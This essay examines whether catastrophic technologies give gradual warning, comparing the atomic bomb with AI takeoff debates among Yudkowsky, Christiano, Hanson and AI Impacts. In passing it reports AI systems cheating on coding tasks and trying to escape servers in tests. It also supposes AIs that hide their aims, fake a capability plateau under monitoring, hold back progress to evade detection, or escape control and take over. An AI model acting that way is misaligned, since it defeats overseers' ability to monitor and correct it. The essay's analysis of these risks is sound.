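# Should gradual warning signs be expected before a sudden technological danger?

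## The claim, and what counts as a warning

No explosive before 1945 was much stronger, weight for weight, than TNT. The atomic bombs of that year were thousands of times stronger.

Some people who worry about artificial intelligence take this jump as a model of what AI could do. Their worry concerns systems that would outperform people at practically every intellectual task, for which the usual name is superintelligence. They fear that humans could lose control of such systems and might not survive the loss. Nothing AI has done so far comes near that scale, and the argument from the bomb is that this record should reassure people rather little. It has four steps:

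1. Some technologies become catastrophic without first causing smaller harms of the same kind.
2. AI may be one of these technologies.
3. If it is, the lack of small AI disasters up to now is only weak evidence that AI is safe.
4. People therefore have to judge the danger from an understanding of how it would work, and start preparing before much harm has occurred.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar claim in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They see no reason for harm to grow in proportion to capability, and note that early primates partway to becoming human did not get partway to the Moon. They advise against waiting for a stark and clear warning.

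Few people deny that a technology can become catastrophic without milder precedents, since the atomic bomb did. They disagree about how much one case proves. *Uncontrollable super powerful explosives* is a dialogue in which two researchers of the late nineteenth century argue over whether vastly stronger explosives will ever come. One reader objected that the example was cherry-picked, because someone could have used the same style of reasoning to predict personal jetpacks for everyone or routine trips to Mars. The author replied that readers should forget how things turned out and ask whose arguments made sense given what people knew then. That seems fair, but it also means that the bomb alone can't establish whether AI will become dangerous without warning.

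Whether there was a warning also depends on what counts as the catastrophe. If the destruction of a city counts, no milder event of the same kind came before Hiroshima. If the catastrophe is a nuclear war that ends civilisation, then Hiroshima and Nagasaki were the milder precedent. *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)* takes the second view, saying that by the start of the Cold War the two bombings had left no one in doubt about what the weapons could do.

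Most of the dispute is over whether AI is comparable to nuclear weapons. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, attributes the jump in explosive power to the move from chemical to nuclear energy, two natural sources of very different strength with nothing in between. It sees no obvious counterpart in AI. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, calls the comparison with sudden nuclear attack misleadingly simple and warns that it could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. But the essay *Warning shots* holds that nuclear weapons are perhaps the best comparison available, because a single AI incident could kill everyone and nobody can count on a smaller one happening first. The AI Impacts objection is the most specific, but it shows only that no mechanism for a similar jump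 in AI is known. The mechanism for the jump in explosives was also unknown until fission was discovered in 1938.

People who expect AI to fail mildly before it fails badly will also reject the claim that a record without small disasters is weak evidence of safety. They think a real danger would produce small disasters first, so the absence of these is some evidence against the danger.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a clear warning would help only a society that had prepared to use it. Someone who fully expects such warnings can agree, so people can support early preparation without accepting the premises that lead to it here. Others would rather wait for more evidence, because a danger that has already appeared is easier to understand and a remedy is more likely to fit it.

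### Kinds of warning

There can be warnings without small disasters. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves list AI systems that cheated on coding problems and that tried, in laboratory tests, to escape the servers they ran on. People on both sides use "warning" to mean several different things, which the table separates.

| Kind of warning | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Milder precedent | A smaller harm of the same kind as the feared one, occurring earlier | A river floods a few cellars, years before it floods the town |
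| Warning shot | An event short of catastrophe that shows a danger is real, early enough to act on | A driver nods off, drifts onto the rumble strip and wakes |
| Theoretical warning | A reason to expect a danger that comes from understanding how it would work, before any instance of it | Someone who knows a little chemistry keeps bleach away from acid without ever having smelled chlorine |
| Leading indicator | A measurable quantity that changes gradually before a sudden effect appears | The fuel gauge sinks while the engine runs as well as ever, until it stops |
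| Fire alarm | A signal that makes it common knowledge that action is due, whatever its strength as evidence | The office bell rings; it is probably burnt toast, but everyone can leave without looking foolish |

A case can have one of these without the others. The atomic bomb had a theoretical warning but no milder precedent. According to an article in UnHerd, a British online magazine, the chemist Frederick Soddy argued as early as 1909 that atomic energy was possible, and his work inspired an H. G. Wells novel in which aeroplanes drop atomic weapons. The physicist Ernest Rutherford still dismissed the idea of atomic power in 1933.

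A milder precedent, meaning a smaller harm of the feared kind, may not warn the public about AI if nobody can tell that AI was involved. Suppose someone uses an AI system to make a pathogen and causes a limited outbreak. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay, points out that investigators still have not settled where COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza came from, and that a pathogen might carry no trace of AI's part in its design.

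The phrase "of the same kind" is also open to argument. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to build a devastating bioweapon, after which the AI companies conclude that the real problem was that the wrong person had the tool. On that reading, the attack is a precedent for misuse but provides little evidence about systems that escape human control. So whether an incident counts as a milder precedent depends on which catastrophe one has in mind, and people can disagree about that even if they know all the facts of the incident.

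Strong evidence of a danger does not always cause much alarm, as two cases of attacks on infrastructure show. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021 criminals got into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, drivers queued to panic-buy fuel, and the White House intervened. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* rates the attacks on the Ukrainian grid as more sophisticated and destructive, yet they made little lasting impression outside the security profession. They were better evidence of what hackers can do to physical infrastructure, but the Colonial Pipeline attack was a much stronger fire alarm.

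The same essay uses "warning shot" in a more demanding sense than the table does. To succeed, the event must come in time, be visceral, sudden and unexpected, be blamed on AI, and turn people against further AI development. The conditions other than timeliness mostly concern how people react, so they belong with the fire alarm. An event can fail all of them and still show an attentive observer that a danger is real.

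A weakness of leading indicators is that they usually depend on some theory. For example, a driver who does not know that engines need fuel will not recognize a falling fuel gauge as a warning.

The usefulness of any of the five ultimately depends on lead time, which is the time between a usable warning and the last moment at which a response would still work. A fuel light that comes on with thirty kilometres of fuel left is a good warning if the next filling station is twenty kilometres away. If the station is fifty kilometres away, the light is just as accurate but comes on too late to help.

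### Measuring a jump

The atomic bomb is the standard example of a *discontinuity*, a jump in some measure of a technology far above its past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the size of such a jump by how many years earlier the progress came than the past trend predicted.

The group's own example goes like this. A measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later a new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have needed 100 years. They took 5, so the development arrived 95 years early, and the discontinuity is 95 years. As a formula, for a trend that rises in a straight line:

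years early = (new value − last value) ÷ (past progress per year) − (years elapsed)

The subtraction at the end excludes jumps that only make up for a stall, which AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explicitly says do not count. If the measure had stood still for a century and then gained all 200 units at once, the formula would give 100 − 100 = 0. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It calls a jump robust if a researcher judges that it clearly broke from a well-established trend, since it is unsurprising for a point to miss a line through sparse or irregular data.

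The result depends partly on the shape assumed for the past trend. If the researcher treats the 600 units as growing exponentially, by a third of one per cent a year, the same jump to 800 is about 81 years ahead of the trend. The choice of shape makes little difference here, but it can make a very large one. By the group's figures, the steamship *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

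Whether a technology counts as a discontinuity also depends on the measure used. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* reports that the atomic bomb was a jump in explosive energy per kilogram equal to about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. In energy per dollar, it may have been no advance. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost an estimated $10,000, and the same energy from an early atomic bomb cost roughly $17,000, excluding development. The price data are thin, and the TNT figure leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb, but the data don't suggest a jump.

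The method also has a gap that matters for the argument about AI. It needs at least two earlier data points to establish a trend that could be broken. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human abilities) sets aside cases in which a quantity goes from zero to something for the first time. A harm that has never happened is such a quantity, so it can arrive without any milder precedent and still not be counted as a discontinuity.

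### Capability, harm and surprise

The years in this calculation usually describe capability, such as strength, speed or height. A jump in capability need not bring a jump in harm. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of short messages across the ocean about two thousand years ahead of trend, by AI Impacts' figures, but that jump in speed hurt no one.

The harm a system could do can also increase suddenly while its capability grows gradually. One commenter on Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022), an essay on how beliefs about sudden change shape views of AI safety, gives the example of a system that could not kill everyone whatever it tried, followed a day later by one that is only very slightly more capable and could.

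Surprise is a third thing, and it depends on the observer. The physicists who built the atomic bomb expected the jump that surprised everyone else. Gradual progress can also surprise people. Sammy Martin's *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020) describes AI companies that "go quiet" and keep their advances to themselves, so that a superintelligence seems to appear from nowhere even though its abilities grew continuously.

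### Fast is not the same as discontinuous

Much of the debate concerns *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. Kulveit illustrates this with two cliffs. One is a true step, with nothing between the bottom and the top. The other looks like a step from far away but is a very steep slope with places in between. For AI, these intermediate stages would be systems that are somewhat general, or that try to deceive people but do it badly. Martin cites the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano for the view that takeoff will be like the steep slope, with merely very powerful AI arriving before incredibly powerful AI, probably by some years. Christiano still expects very rapid change, as a further acceleration of the growth curve that human economies are already on.

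How useful intermediate levels of capability are as warnings depends on how long they last. A capability that doubles at a steady rate passes one tenth of any given level about 3.3 doublings before it reaches that level. Growth is equally smooth whether a doubling takes a year or a week, but the lead time is more than three years in the first case and 23 days in the second. A commenter asked Kulveit about a system that improves continuously from the level of a small child to superintelligence within 24 hours, and saw no practical difference between that and a jump. Kulveit answered that developers who monitored the training could still stop it partway, which they could not do with a true jump. That is right if the developers do monitor the training and are willing to act on what they see. Another commenter doubted that monitoring would be enough, since a system might fake a plateau at around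 human level while it kept improving.

Aryeh Englander's *More on disambiguating “discontinuity”* (2020) distinguishes whether progress breaks from its earlier curve, how steep the curve is, and how much calendar time passes. Whether people can respond depends largely on that time, although gradual progress might also give them nearly-as-capable AI systems to help. More time does not ensure that they notice the danger. Englander suggests that when progress is continuous, slow and spread over many years, people may get used to each change and miss the danger until it is too late. An abrupt jump would at least attract attention, but might leave no time to respond.

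## The case that a sudden danger may give no gradual warning

The argument from explosives is strongest when the people discussing it don't yet know about nuclear energy. In a short version of the dialogue, which Sammy Martin set in 1870, two physicists discuss whether explosive power will ever jump. The gradualist thinks the jump has already happened, with black powder, dynamite and the fuse, and expects only small improvements from now on, as is usual for a technology with many people working on it and many routes to progress.

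The catastrophist answers that this expectation counts for little once there is an *existence proof*, an actual example showing that something is possible. The catastrophist's example is the sun, which warms the entire Earth. A source of energy far more powerful than gunpowder must therefore exist, and some day people will learn to release it. The gradualist replies that the sun is probably just a giant ball of gas that heats up as it collapses under its own weight. To copy it, people would have to build stars, and they would start with small heaps of gas and work up to larger ones.

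The catastrophist then cites the physicist Lord Kelvin's calculation that gravitational collapse could keep the sun shining for only a few million years. The Earth is far older than that, so the sun must run on an unknown energy source. It would be a strange coincidence if explosives using this source turned out about as powerful as the best chemical ones. Even if engineers made chemical explosives somewhat stronger and the new ones somewhat weaker, a gap would probably remain. The catastrophist can't say when the discovery will come or exactly how powerful the result will be. The gradualist eventually accepts the logic but doubts Kelvin's figure.

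The proof was less conclusive in 1870 than it appears in the dialogue. Kelvin actually estimated in 1862 that the sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years and almost certainly for less than 500 million. Charles Darwin had put the age of one English landscape, the Weald, at 300 million years, and Kelvin concluded that Darwin was wrong. He mentioned "sources now unknown to us" only as something that might keep the sun shining in the future. So a well-informed person in 1870 had two estimates that were hard to reconcile, and could resolve the conflict by rejecting the geological one.

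Someone who trusted Darwin's estimate could have gone further than the catastrophist does and calculated how much energy the unknown source had supplied. If gravity accounts for 100 million years of sunshine and the unknown source for the other 200 million, modern figures for the sun's mass and brightness imply that the source supplied at least 1.2 million megajoules for each kilogram of the sun. That is about 260,000 times what a kilogram of TNT releases. The catastrophist would have been right about the energy but would have had little basis for predicting an atomic bomb. The sun releases its energy at about a fifth of a milliwatt per kilogram, thousands of times less than a resting human body, and one reader of the dialogue objected that nobody could infer from this that the energy can come out all at once, as it must in a bomb. The first atomic bombs also split heavy atoms, which is not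 how the sun works.

### Why there were no feeble atomic bombs

A stronger source of power also doesn't have to be strong at first. Katja Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, gives the example of turbojet cars. A turbojet can drive a car much faster than a piston engine can, yet the first turbojet cars to beat piston-engined ones were only slightly faster, and then kept improving. Grace suspects that this pattern is common, perhaps because people introduce a new technology as soon as it works at all. If so, new technologies would often start out near the level of the old ones, and the catastrophist's coincidence is not so strange.

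Nuclear weapons did not follow this pattern, and Grace gives two reasons. The first is the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Of the materials she lists, hydrogen stores the most chemical energy, at 142 megajoules per kilogram, while the weakest nuclear source, the decay of tritium, releases more than 580,000. The second reason is critical mass. An explosion needs a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting atom split others, and if a bomb is too small or too loosely packed, too many neutrons escape to sustain the reaction. Grace concludes that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent a little on weapons research every year, they would never have seen a bomb only slightly better than TNT.

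A commenter disputed this, pointing out that bombs made from plutonium of the grade that ordinary reactors produce can "fizzle", blowing themselves apart before they release much energy, and that the United States later built a nuclear weapon, the Davy Crockett, with the force of only 10 tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that the Davy Crockett still looks like a nuclear weapon if one measures power relative to weight. They added that a weak bomb that costs as much as a strong one might as well not exist, since nobody would build it first. That seems the better way to put Grace's point. Warning depends on whether a weak version is easier to make than a strong one, because a weak version that is merely possible may never be built.

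### Human intelligence in the place of the sun

Catastrophists cite the human mind as proof that gradual improvement can lead to a sudden jump in ability. They say that evolution improved our ancestors' brains bit by bit until it happened to produce the core of general reasoning. After that, a species that had been good at tasks like recognizing bananas went on to build spaceships. They expect AI to go through a similar but sharper change, because computers work so much faster than evolution.

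Gradualists argue instead that human brains merely passed the point at which people could accumulate culture, and that culture then produced spaceships over thousands of years. On this account, human intelligence is a scaled-up version of something that already existed, just as the gradualist of 1870 thought the sun was familiar physics on a larger scale.

Martin points out where the analogy fails. Kelvin's calculation ruled out the known energy sources for the sun, for anyone who accepted that the Earth was old. Nobody has a comparable calculation showing that human intelligence can't be a scaled-up version of what apes or existing AI systems have. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who debated this with Yudkowsky, described Yudkowsky's position as a set of linked intuitions pointing towards a future theory of intelligence that he can't yet state precisely. Ngo added that any scientific theory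 may look like this before someone finds it. That is a fair point, but an intuition that may become a theory is still much weaker than a calculation that rules out the alternatives.

### How far ahead people can see

People might get little warning even if the technology advances gradually, because they are bad at judging how close a development is. Yudkowsky argued this in 2017 against the idea that work on AI safety could wait until human-level AI was clearly near. He wrote that important developments often seem decades away until a few years before they arrive, sometimes even to the people who will bring them about. He gives two main examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew in 1903. The physicist Enrico Fermi doubted that a uranium chain reaction was possible, and three years later he achieved one.

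All the versions of Wilbur Wright's remark are recollections. The fifty years come from a speech he gave in Paris in 1908, which the website Great Aviation Quotes reproduces. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes another account by Wilbur, in which he predicted that people would fly, but not "within our lifetime". Orville remembered the figure as a thousand years. The exact number is therefore uncertain, but the pessimism was real. When Wilbur made the remark, the brothers considered that year's experiments a failure and doubted that they would ever resume them.

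A better instrument changed the brothers' minds. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*, their 1901 glider produced too little lift, and they suspected the published data they had used to design it. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, tried some 200 wing shapes, and then tested 38 model wings systematically. By mid-December they had traced the main error to a number in the standard formula for lift, which engineers had accepted for almost 150 years. This removed the obstacle behind Wilbur's forecast about four months after he made it.

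Yudkowsky also argues that people judge how far off something is by how hard the work feels with present tools. Work at the frontier always feels hard, because anything that has become easy is left to students. He asked on Twitter how many years ago the whole research community could do no more with neural networks than one graduate student could now do in a week. The most common answer was five. He suspects that Ernest Rutherford made the same mistake when he dismissed atomic power in 1933, because physicists then had to split atoms laboriously by hand.

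The Wright example only partly supports his argument. The 1901 glider had just set a distance record of 389 feet, and the engineer Octave Chanute, who was present, told the brothers that nobody had achieved better results. Someone who went by the measurements might have forecast better than Wilbur did. The first powered flight also covered only 120 feet and endangered only the pilot. So people can be badly wrong about when a technology will arrive and still see many weak versions of it before a dangerous one.

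Wilbur's forecast is also a selected example, because people remember it for being so wrong. Yudkowsky grants that many people who called flight decades away were right at the time. He argues that not seeing how to do something feels the same fifty years before it happens as two years before, so the feeling is a poor guide to the date. Selection doesn't undermine that claim, but two famous cases can't show how often the feeling is misleading.

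Outsiders get even less warning, because progress depends on the people who know most, and nearly everyone else judges by what they know themselves. On 9 October 1903, after a failed trial by the Wrights' rival Samuel Langley, a *New York Times* editorial predicted that a working flying machine would take one to ten million years. The Wrights flew 69 days later. Experience with an older technology may not help either. Admiral William Leahy, Chief of Staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." For AI, the strength of this argument depends on how far companies' best internal systems are ahead of those outsiders can examine.

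Yudkowsky doubted that confident forecasts about AI rested on any model. At a conference where a panel of famous researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. AI systems then scored 50 to 60 per cent, and within months one reached about 70. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this did not refute the prediction, but the margin had shrunk quickly.

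A survey gives stronger evidence that such forecasts are fragile. Grace and colleagues collected predictions from 352 researchers who had presented at two major machine-learning conferences in 2015. Respondents gave even odds that within 121 years machines would be able to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. A random subset, asked about every *task*, gave even odds within 44 years. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so a difference of 77 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

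Progress in AI is also hard to interpret after it happens. The first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with methods that did not carry over to much else. Some people had thought that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to do this, so observers learned more about chess than about how near general AI was.

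These are equally good reasons to distrust anyone who is sure that a danger is far away or sure that it is close. Yudkowsky accepts this, since he thinks confident predictions of timing are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. His own forecast is harder to defend. He gave substantial probability to a future in which people outside the leading project see few signs until something like Hiroshima happens, arguing that this scenario is simple and every alternative adds details that may be false. But he is comparing one broad possibility with several narrow ones. The possibility that outsiders see some clear signs first is just as simple, and the arguments about foresight give little reason to prefer either.

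### A tenth of the planet

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. To escape human control permanently, an AI would have to overcome everything people could do to stop it, and an AI with much less ability than that would achieve very little by trying. Similarly, a thief who knows nine of the ten digits of a safe's combination doesn't get nine tenths of the money.

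They suggest that there may be no unmistakably alarming behaviour that an AI could show while still too weak to be dangerous. They also expect that any disaster people could still respond to would come from a much weaker AI, because a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that let someone switch it off at the last moment. An AI that hid its aims would give even less warning.

It seems right that harm need not grow in proportion to ability, but this doesn't show that harm would stay near zero until the end. A thief may try a safe too early and set off an alarm, and an AI that overestimates itself could make a similar mistake. There are also many outcomes between no damage and the death of everyone, and whether AI systems of middling ability would cause some of them depends on how those systems behave.

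The comparison with primates has a similar limit. Our ancestors did not get a tenth of the way to the Moon, but they made stone tools and controlled fire long before anyone built a rocket. Measuring their distance from the Earth's surface would have given an observer no warning until the space age, while watching what they could make would have given hundreds of thousands of years' notice. So the argument is much stronger against waiting for smaller disasters than against watching for growing abilities.

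### Whether the argument proves too much

One objection is that Martin chose nuclear weapons in hindsight, when jetpacks for everyone and routine travel to Mars never came. Those examples show that a technology people can imagine may never arrive, which lowers the overall risk of a sudden danger. But they don't show that the technology would arrive gradually if it came. Mars was also never a good candidate for a surprise, because someone who expected travel there would have expected satellites, probes and trips to the Moon first.

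*Analysis of superbombs as a global threat*, an anonymous and undated draft that reads like a parody, presses the same worry harder. Its subject is bombs more destructive than all existing human weapons put together. Stars are sometimes destroyed, so such bombs must be possible, and people will presumably build them if civilisation lasts long enough. To estimate how fast this could happen, it uses a formula that copies one the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for AI:

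rate of change in explosive power = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into the problem, and recalcitrance is the effort each piece of progress takes. Recalcitrance could be low, because only a single insight might be missing, or because a new design might immediately work with fuels that people have spent centuries perfecting. Optimization power should be high, because the first team to succeed would presumably control the world. The draft concludes that superbombs will probably develop over minutes to years and leave humanity unprepared.

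With few changes, this argument about bombs would produce an alarming forecast for any powerful technology that governments would pay for, which is the main danger of arguing from what might be easy.

A defender of the original argument can reply that it requires either an existence proof or a specific mechanism for a jump, not just imagination. But superbombs have an existence proof too, because stars explode, although not on a scale that people could copy. The human brain is a much better existence proof in this respect. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on roughly 20 watts, and evolved without any design, so it is good evidence that people could eventually build something with human abilities. It is weaker evidence for intelligence far beyond the human level, although it would be odd if evolution had happened to stop at the highest level possible.

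An existence proof also doesn't establish whether the first version would be weak, which determines whether there are milder precedents. The cases look quite different when we consider this question separately.

| Case | Is there an example of something far stronger? | Is it more than a scaled-up version of what people already have? | Must the first version be strong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives, as seen in 1870 | Yes, the sun | Yes, if the Earth is old enough | Nobody could tell |
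| Explosives, as physicists saw them in the early 1940s | Yes, fission in the laboratory | Yes, the energy is nuclear | Yes, largely because of critical mass |
| Turbojet cars | Yes, jet aircraft | Yes, the engine is different | No |
| Superbombs | Yes, exploding stars | Unclear | No known reason |
| AI | Yes, up to the human level | Disputed | No known reason |

Requiring a mechanism for a sudden jump keeps the argument from justifying alarm about every technology, since few have anything like a critical mass. But AI does not clearly meet this requirement. Its position is roughly that of explosives in 1870, when it was reasonable to worry about a sudden jump but nobody had a strong reason to predict one.

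*Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on how abruptly AI might take off, proposes a mechanism that would change the last entry in the table. It suggests that intelligence has a fairly simple, undiscovered core that is far more powerful than existing methods. Large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, would not contain it. Once someone found the core, reaching superintelligence would take very little further research. The takeoff would then be extremely sharp and would probably happen within one project, even if the AI never worked on improving itself. The system would take over before anyone had put it to use, inside the company or outside it. Milder mishaps with language models would then be poor precedents for such a system, much as accidents with dynamite revealed nothing about fission.

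The main support for such a core is again the human brain, but gradualists attribute human success to culture, which explains many of the same facts without a core. The more that language models achieve through steady improvement of known methods, the less reason there is to think that human abilities depend on a single missing discovery. That evidence can make the hypothesis less likely but can't rule it out, just as even perfect knowledge of chemical explosives would not have shown a physicist in 1870 whether a nuclear one was possible.

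## The case that milder problems will come first

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson says he expects most problems with AI to appear as problems with cars do, with plenty of warning. Most car crashes are small and local, and they happen often enough that engineers can study real ones before deciding what to fix. Hanson bases his view on the history of innovation. Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion from the way developers work, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach it from how slowly societies adopt new tools. These arguments have different premises, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

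### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson expects AI to become a large part of the world and to deserve a good deal of effort at some point. He argues that it is better to wait, because people will later know more about how the systems work and what goes wrong with them, and money invested in the meantime will have grown. He asks what people in the year 1000 could usefully have done about nuclear war or social media addiction. Engineers do sometimes look for failures that have never happened. In a nuclear plant, for instance, they work through a concrete design and ask what would follow if a particular pipe burst, which they couldn't do with only an abstract description of a future system.

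Waiting is safe only if people can see the danger in time. Hanson argues that this depends on *lumpiness*, the degree to which progress comes in a few large chunks instead of many small ones. Suppose human-level AI is on average two centuries away and will arrive in a single lump that could fall in any year. The chance that it arrives next year is then one in 200, and the chance over the next 20 years is almost 10 per cent. Hanson accepts that people would have to start preparing now in that case. But if human-level AI takes thousands of small advances, it might take 10 per cent more or less time than expected, or between 180 and 220 years, and people can watch it approach.

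He thinks innovation is usually closer to the second case. The largest year-to-year jumps in the best locomotives since about 1800 make up a small part of the total improvement. Big insights also need many small ones to make them work, which spreads out their effects. His most concrete measure is academic citations. These follow about the same distribution in every field, and the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of the total.

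The citation data is weak evidence that milder problems will come first, because physics has the same citation distribution as the other fields and still produced the atomic bomb. Hanson acknowledges that fields may differ in some deeper way that citations don't capture.

In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson describes the future he considers the default. Many competing suppliers sell AI systems of similar ability, the systems improve gradually, and people deal with most problems as they appear. If an AI that schedules a firm's taxis stops sending them where the passengers are, the firm will soon notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole company or army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but Hanson argues that owners already face this danger from human managers and generals, and that the usual safeguards mostly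 work. He adds that rival AIs would hold each other in check and that liability insurance could compensate bystanders.

The point about insurance holds for accidents of ordinary size. Insurers set premiums from records of past losses and pay claims with the premiums of people who were not hurt. They can't do either for a disaster that has never happened and would strike everyone at once.

Hanson's best argument is that progress, though often lumpy within a narrow technology, evens out across a category as wide as energy, transport or mental tasks. Suppose a machine is equally good at 100 tasks, and its general ability is its average performance across them. A breakthrough that doubles its performance at one task overnight raises the average by only 1 per cent. General ability would jump only if one insight improved performance at most of the tasks together. Hanson sees little reason to expect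 that, because he thinks intelligence consists mainly of many specialised tools.

AI's general ability is likely to grow smoothly, but a sudden jump in one narrow ability can be enough for a catastrophe. The atomic bomb was a sudden, very large advance in explosives, yet it made no difference to the world's energy supply in 1945. Similarly, an AI that suddenly became good at designing pathogens, and no better at anything else, could do great harm while broad measures of AI barely moved. Averages over wide categories are therefore a poor way to detect this kind of danger.

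Hanson has said that AI would be an exception if it appeared suddenly and fully formed at one time and place, so that nobody could influence it afterwards. He would also take the possibility more seriously if researchers found single innovations that greatly improved a whole system. He suggests studies that vary both the architecture of an AI system and the effort that goes into building it, to measure how much the architecture matters. A 10 per cent advantage from a better architecture would be useful but would not change much, whereas an architecture that made a system 10 or 100 times better could suddenly put one team far ahead of everyone else. A large architectural difference between human and ape brains would be similar evidence, but he believes the differences are modest.

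### How much depends on the date

Hanson's advice also rested on his view that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He based this estimate on what experienced researchers say about progress in their own specialities over 20 years, which he trusts more than their guesses about AI in general. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that "we know we're not close". He did not object to work on the safety of existing methods if they could lead to human-level AI within 20 years, but he thought this unlikely.

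Smooth progress makes an arrival date easier to predict but does not make it later. If the expected wait is 20 years, a 10 per cent margin of error puts the arrival 18 to 22 years away. Hanson says that people should build up a research field shortly before they need it, and that starting ten or a thousand times too early would be crazy. By the same rule, if a field takes 15 years to build and is needed in 18, work should start within three years.

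The evidence on timing has also changed since 2019, when Hanson pointed out that impressive systems such as the Go program AlphaGo depended on many simplifying assumptions. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published a critical review, written with three colleagues, in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. It examined a Google demonstration in which a team of AI agents had built an operating system. The reviewers found several of Google's claims impossible to check, but still counted the experiment as part of mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks without getting stuck. This evidence makes it much harder to assume that human-level AI is a century away, though it does not show that it is close.

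Even in 2019 Hanson thought that 10 or perhaps 100 people should be thinking about the problem in general terms, and that it might be time to set up a system for tracking how close AI was, which would mean looking for leading indicators. He worried more about the many enthusiasts who talk about AI risk without being able to do much about it. Space enthusiasts have said for 50 years that the time for colonies is now, and he thinks people may no longer listen when that time really comes. Early warnings about AI could have the same effect.

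In his 2022 essay, Robin Hanson asks why early work on controlling AI should be especially valuable if progress doesn't come in unusually large jumps. A commenter on *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk* objects that many people who expect no such jumps, including Christiano, still worry that AI systems will seize power. Hanson would need to say which of their premises is wrong.

### Slightly worse versions

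Christiano's argument would apply even if human-level AI were only a few years away. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises it, someone who can build an impressive thing today could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier. That version would still be worth having, so somebody will usually have built it. Completely new and transformative things should therefore rarely appear without meaningful precursors. In the case of AI, such precursors would let developers test systems just below human level and let governments see that something extraordinary was happening before it became dangerous.

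The argument holds only if people are trying hard to build the weaker version. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo as a jump over earlier Go programs. Christiano answers that too few people cared about computer Go to build the programs in between, and he expects far fewer such jumps once hundreds of billions of dollars are going into AI. The weaker version must also be easier to build, which was not true of atomic bombs.

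Christiano made his expectation testable by predicting that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. The four-year interval must end before the one-year doubling begins, because otherwise any four years containing a one-year doubling would pass the test. Output now grows by roughly 3 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19 per cent a year.

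Two invented growth paths show how the test works.

| Year | Growth on a path that passes | Growth on a path that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 8% | 3% |
| 3 | 25% | 3% |
| 4 | 44% | 3% |
| Years 1 to 4 together | 100% | 13% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Even on the path that passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, growth is normal in the first year and could be mistaken for an exceptional boom in the second. It is unmistakably strange only in the third and fourth years, so even a slow takeoff can give the public only about two years of clear warning from economic data. Whether that is enough depends on how long it takes to agree on a response and carry it out.

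Christiano also gives a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three. After he and Yudkowsky debated the question, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave his version of events a 69 per cent chance, close to his own estimate. A one-in-three chance of little warning is large for a danger of this size, so someone who accepts Christiano's numbers has good reason to prepare for a sudden takeoff while expecting a gradual one.

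### Why output may be the wrong thing to watch

In some of his answers, Yudkowsky accepts that AI may improve smoothly but denies that economic statistics would show it. Governments can keep a useful technology off the market for years, but a dangerous AI would not wait for approval. He has seriously said that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. A dangerous AI might also hide what it can do. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a hostile AI with an IQ of 200 that needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. If its IQ doubled every six months, it could hold back for a year and keep its real progress out of the growth figures until it was too late.

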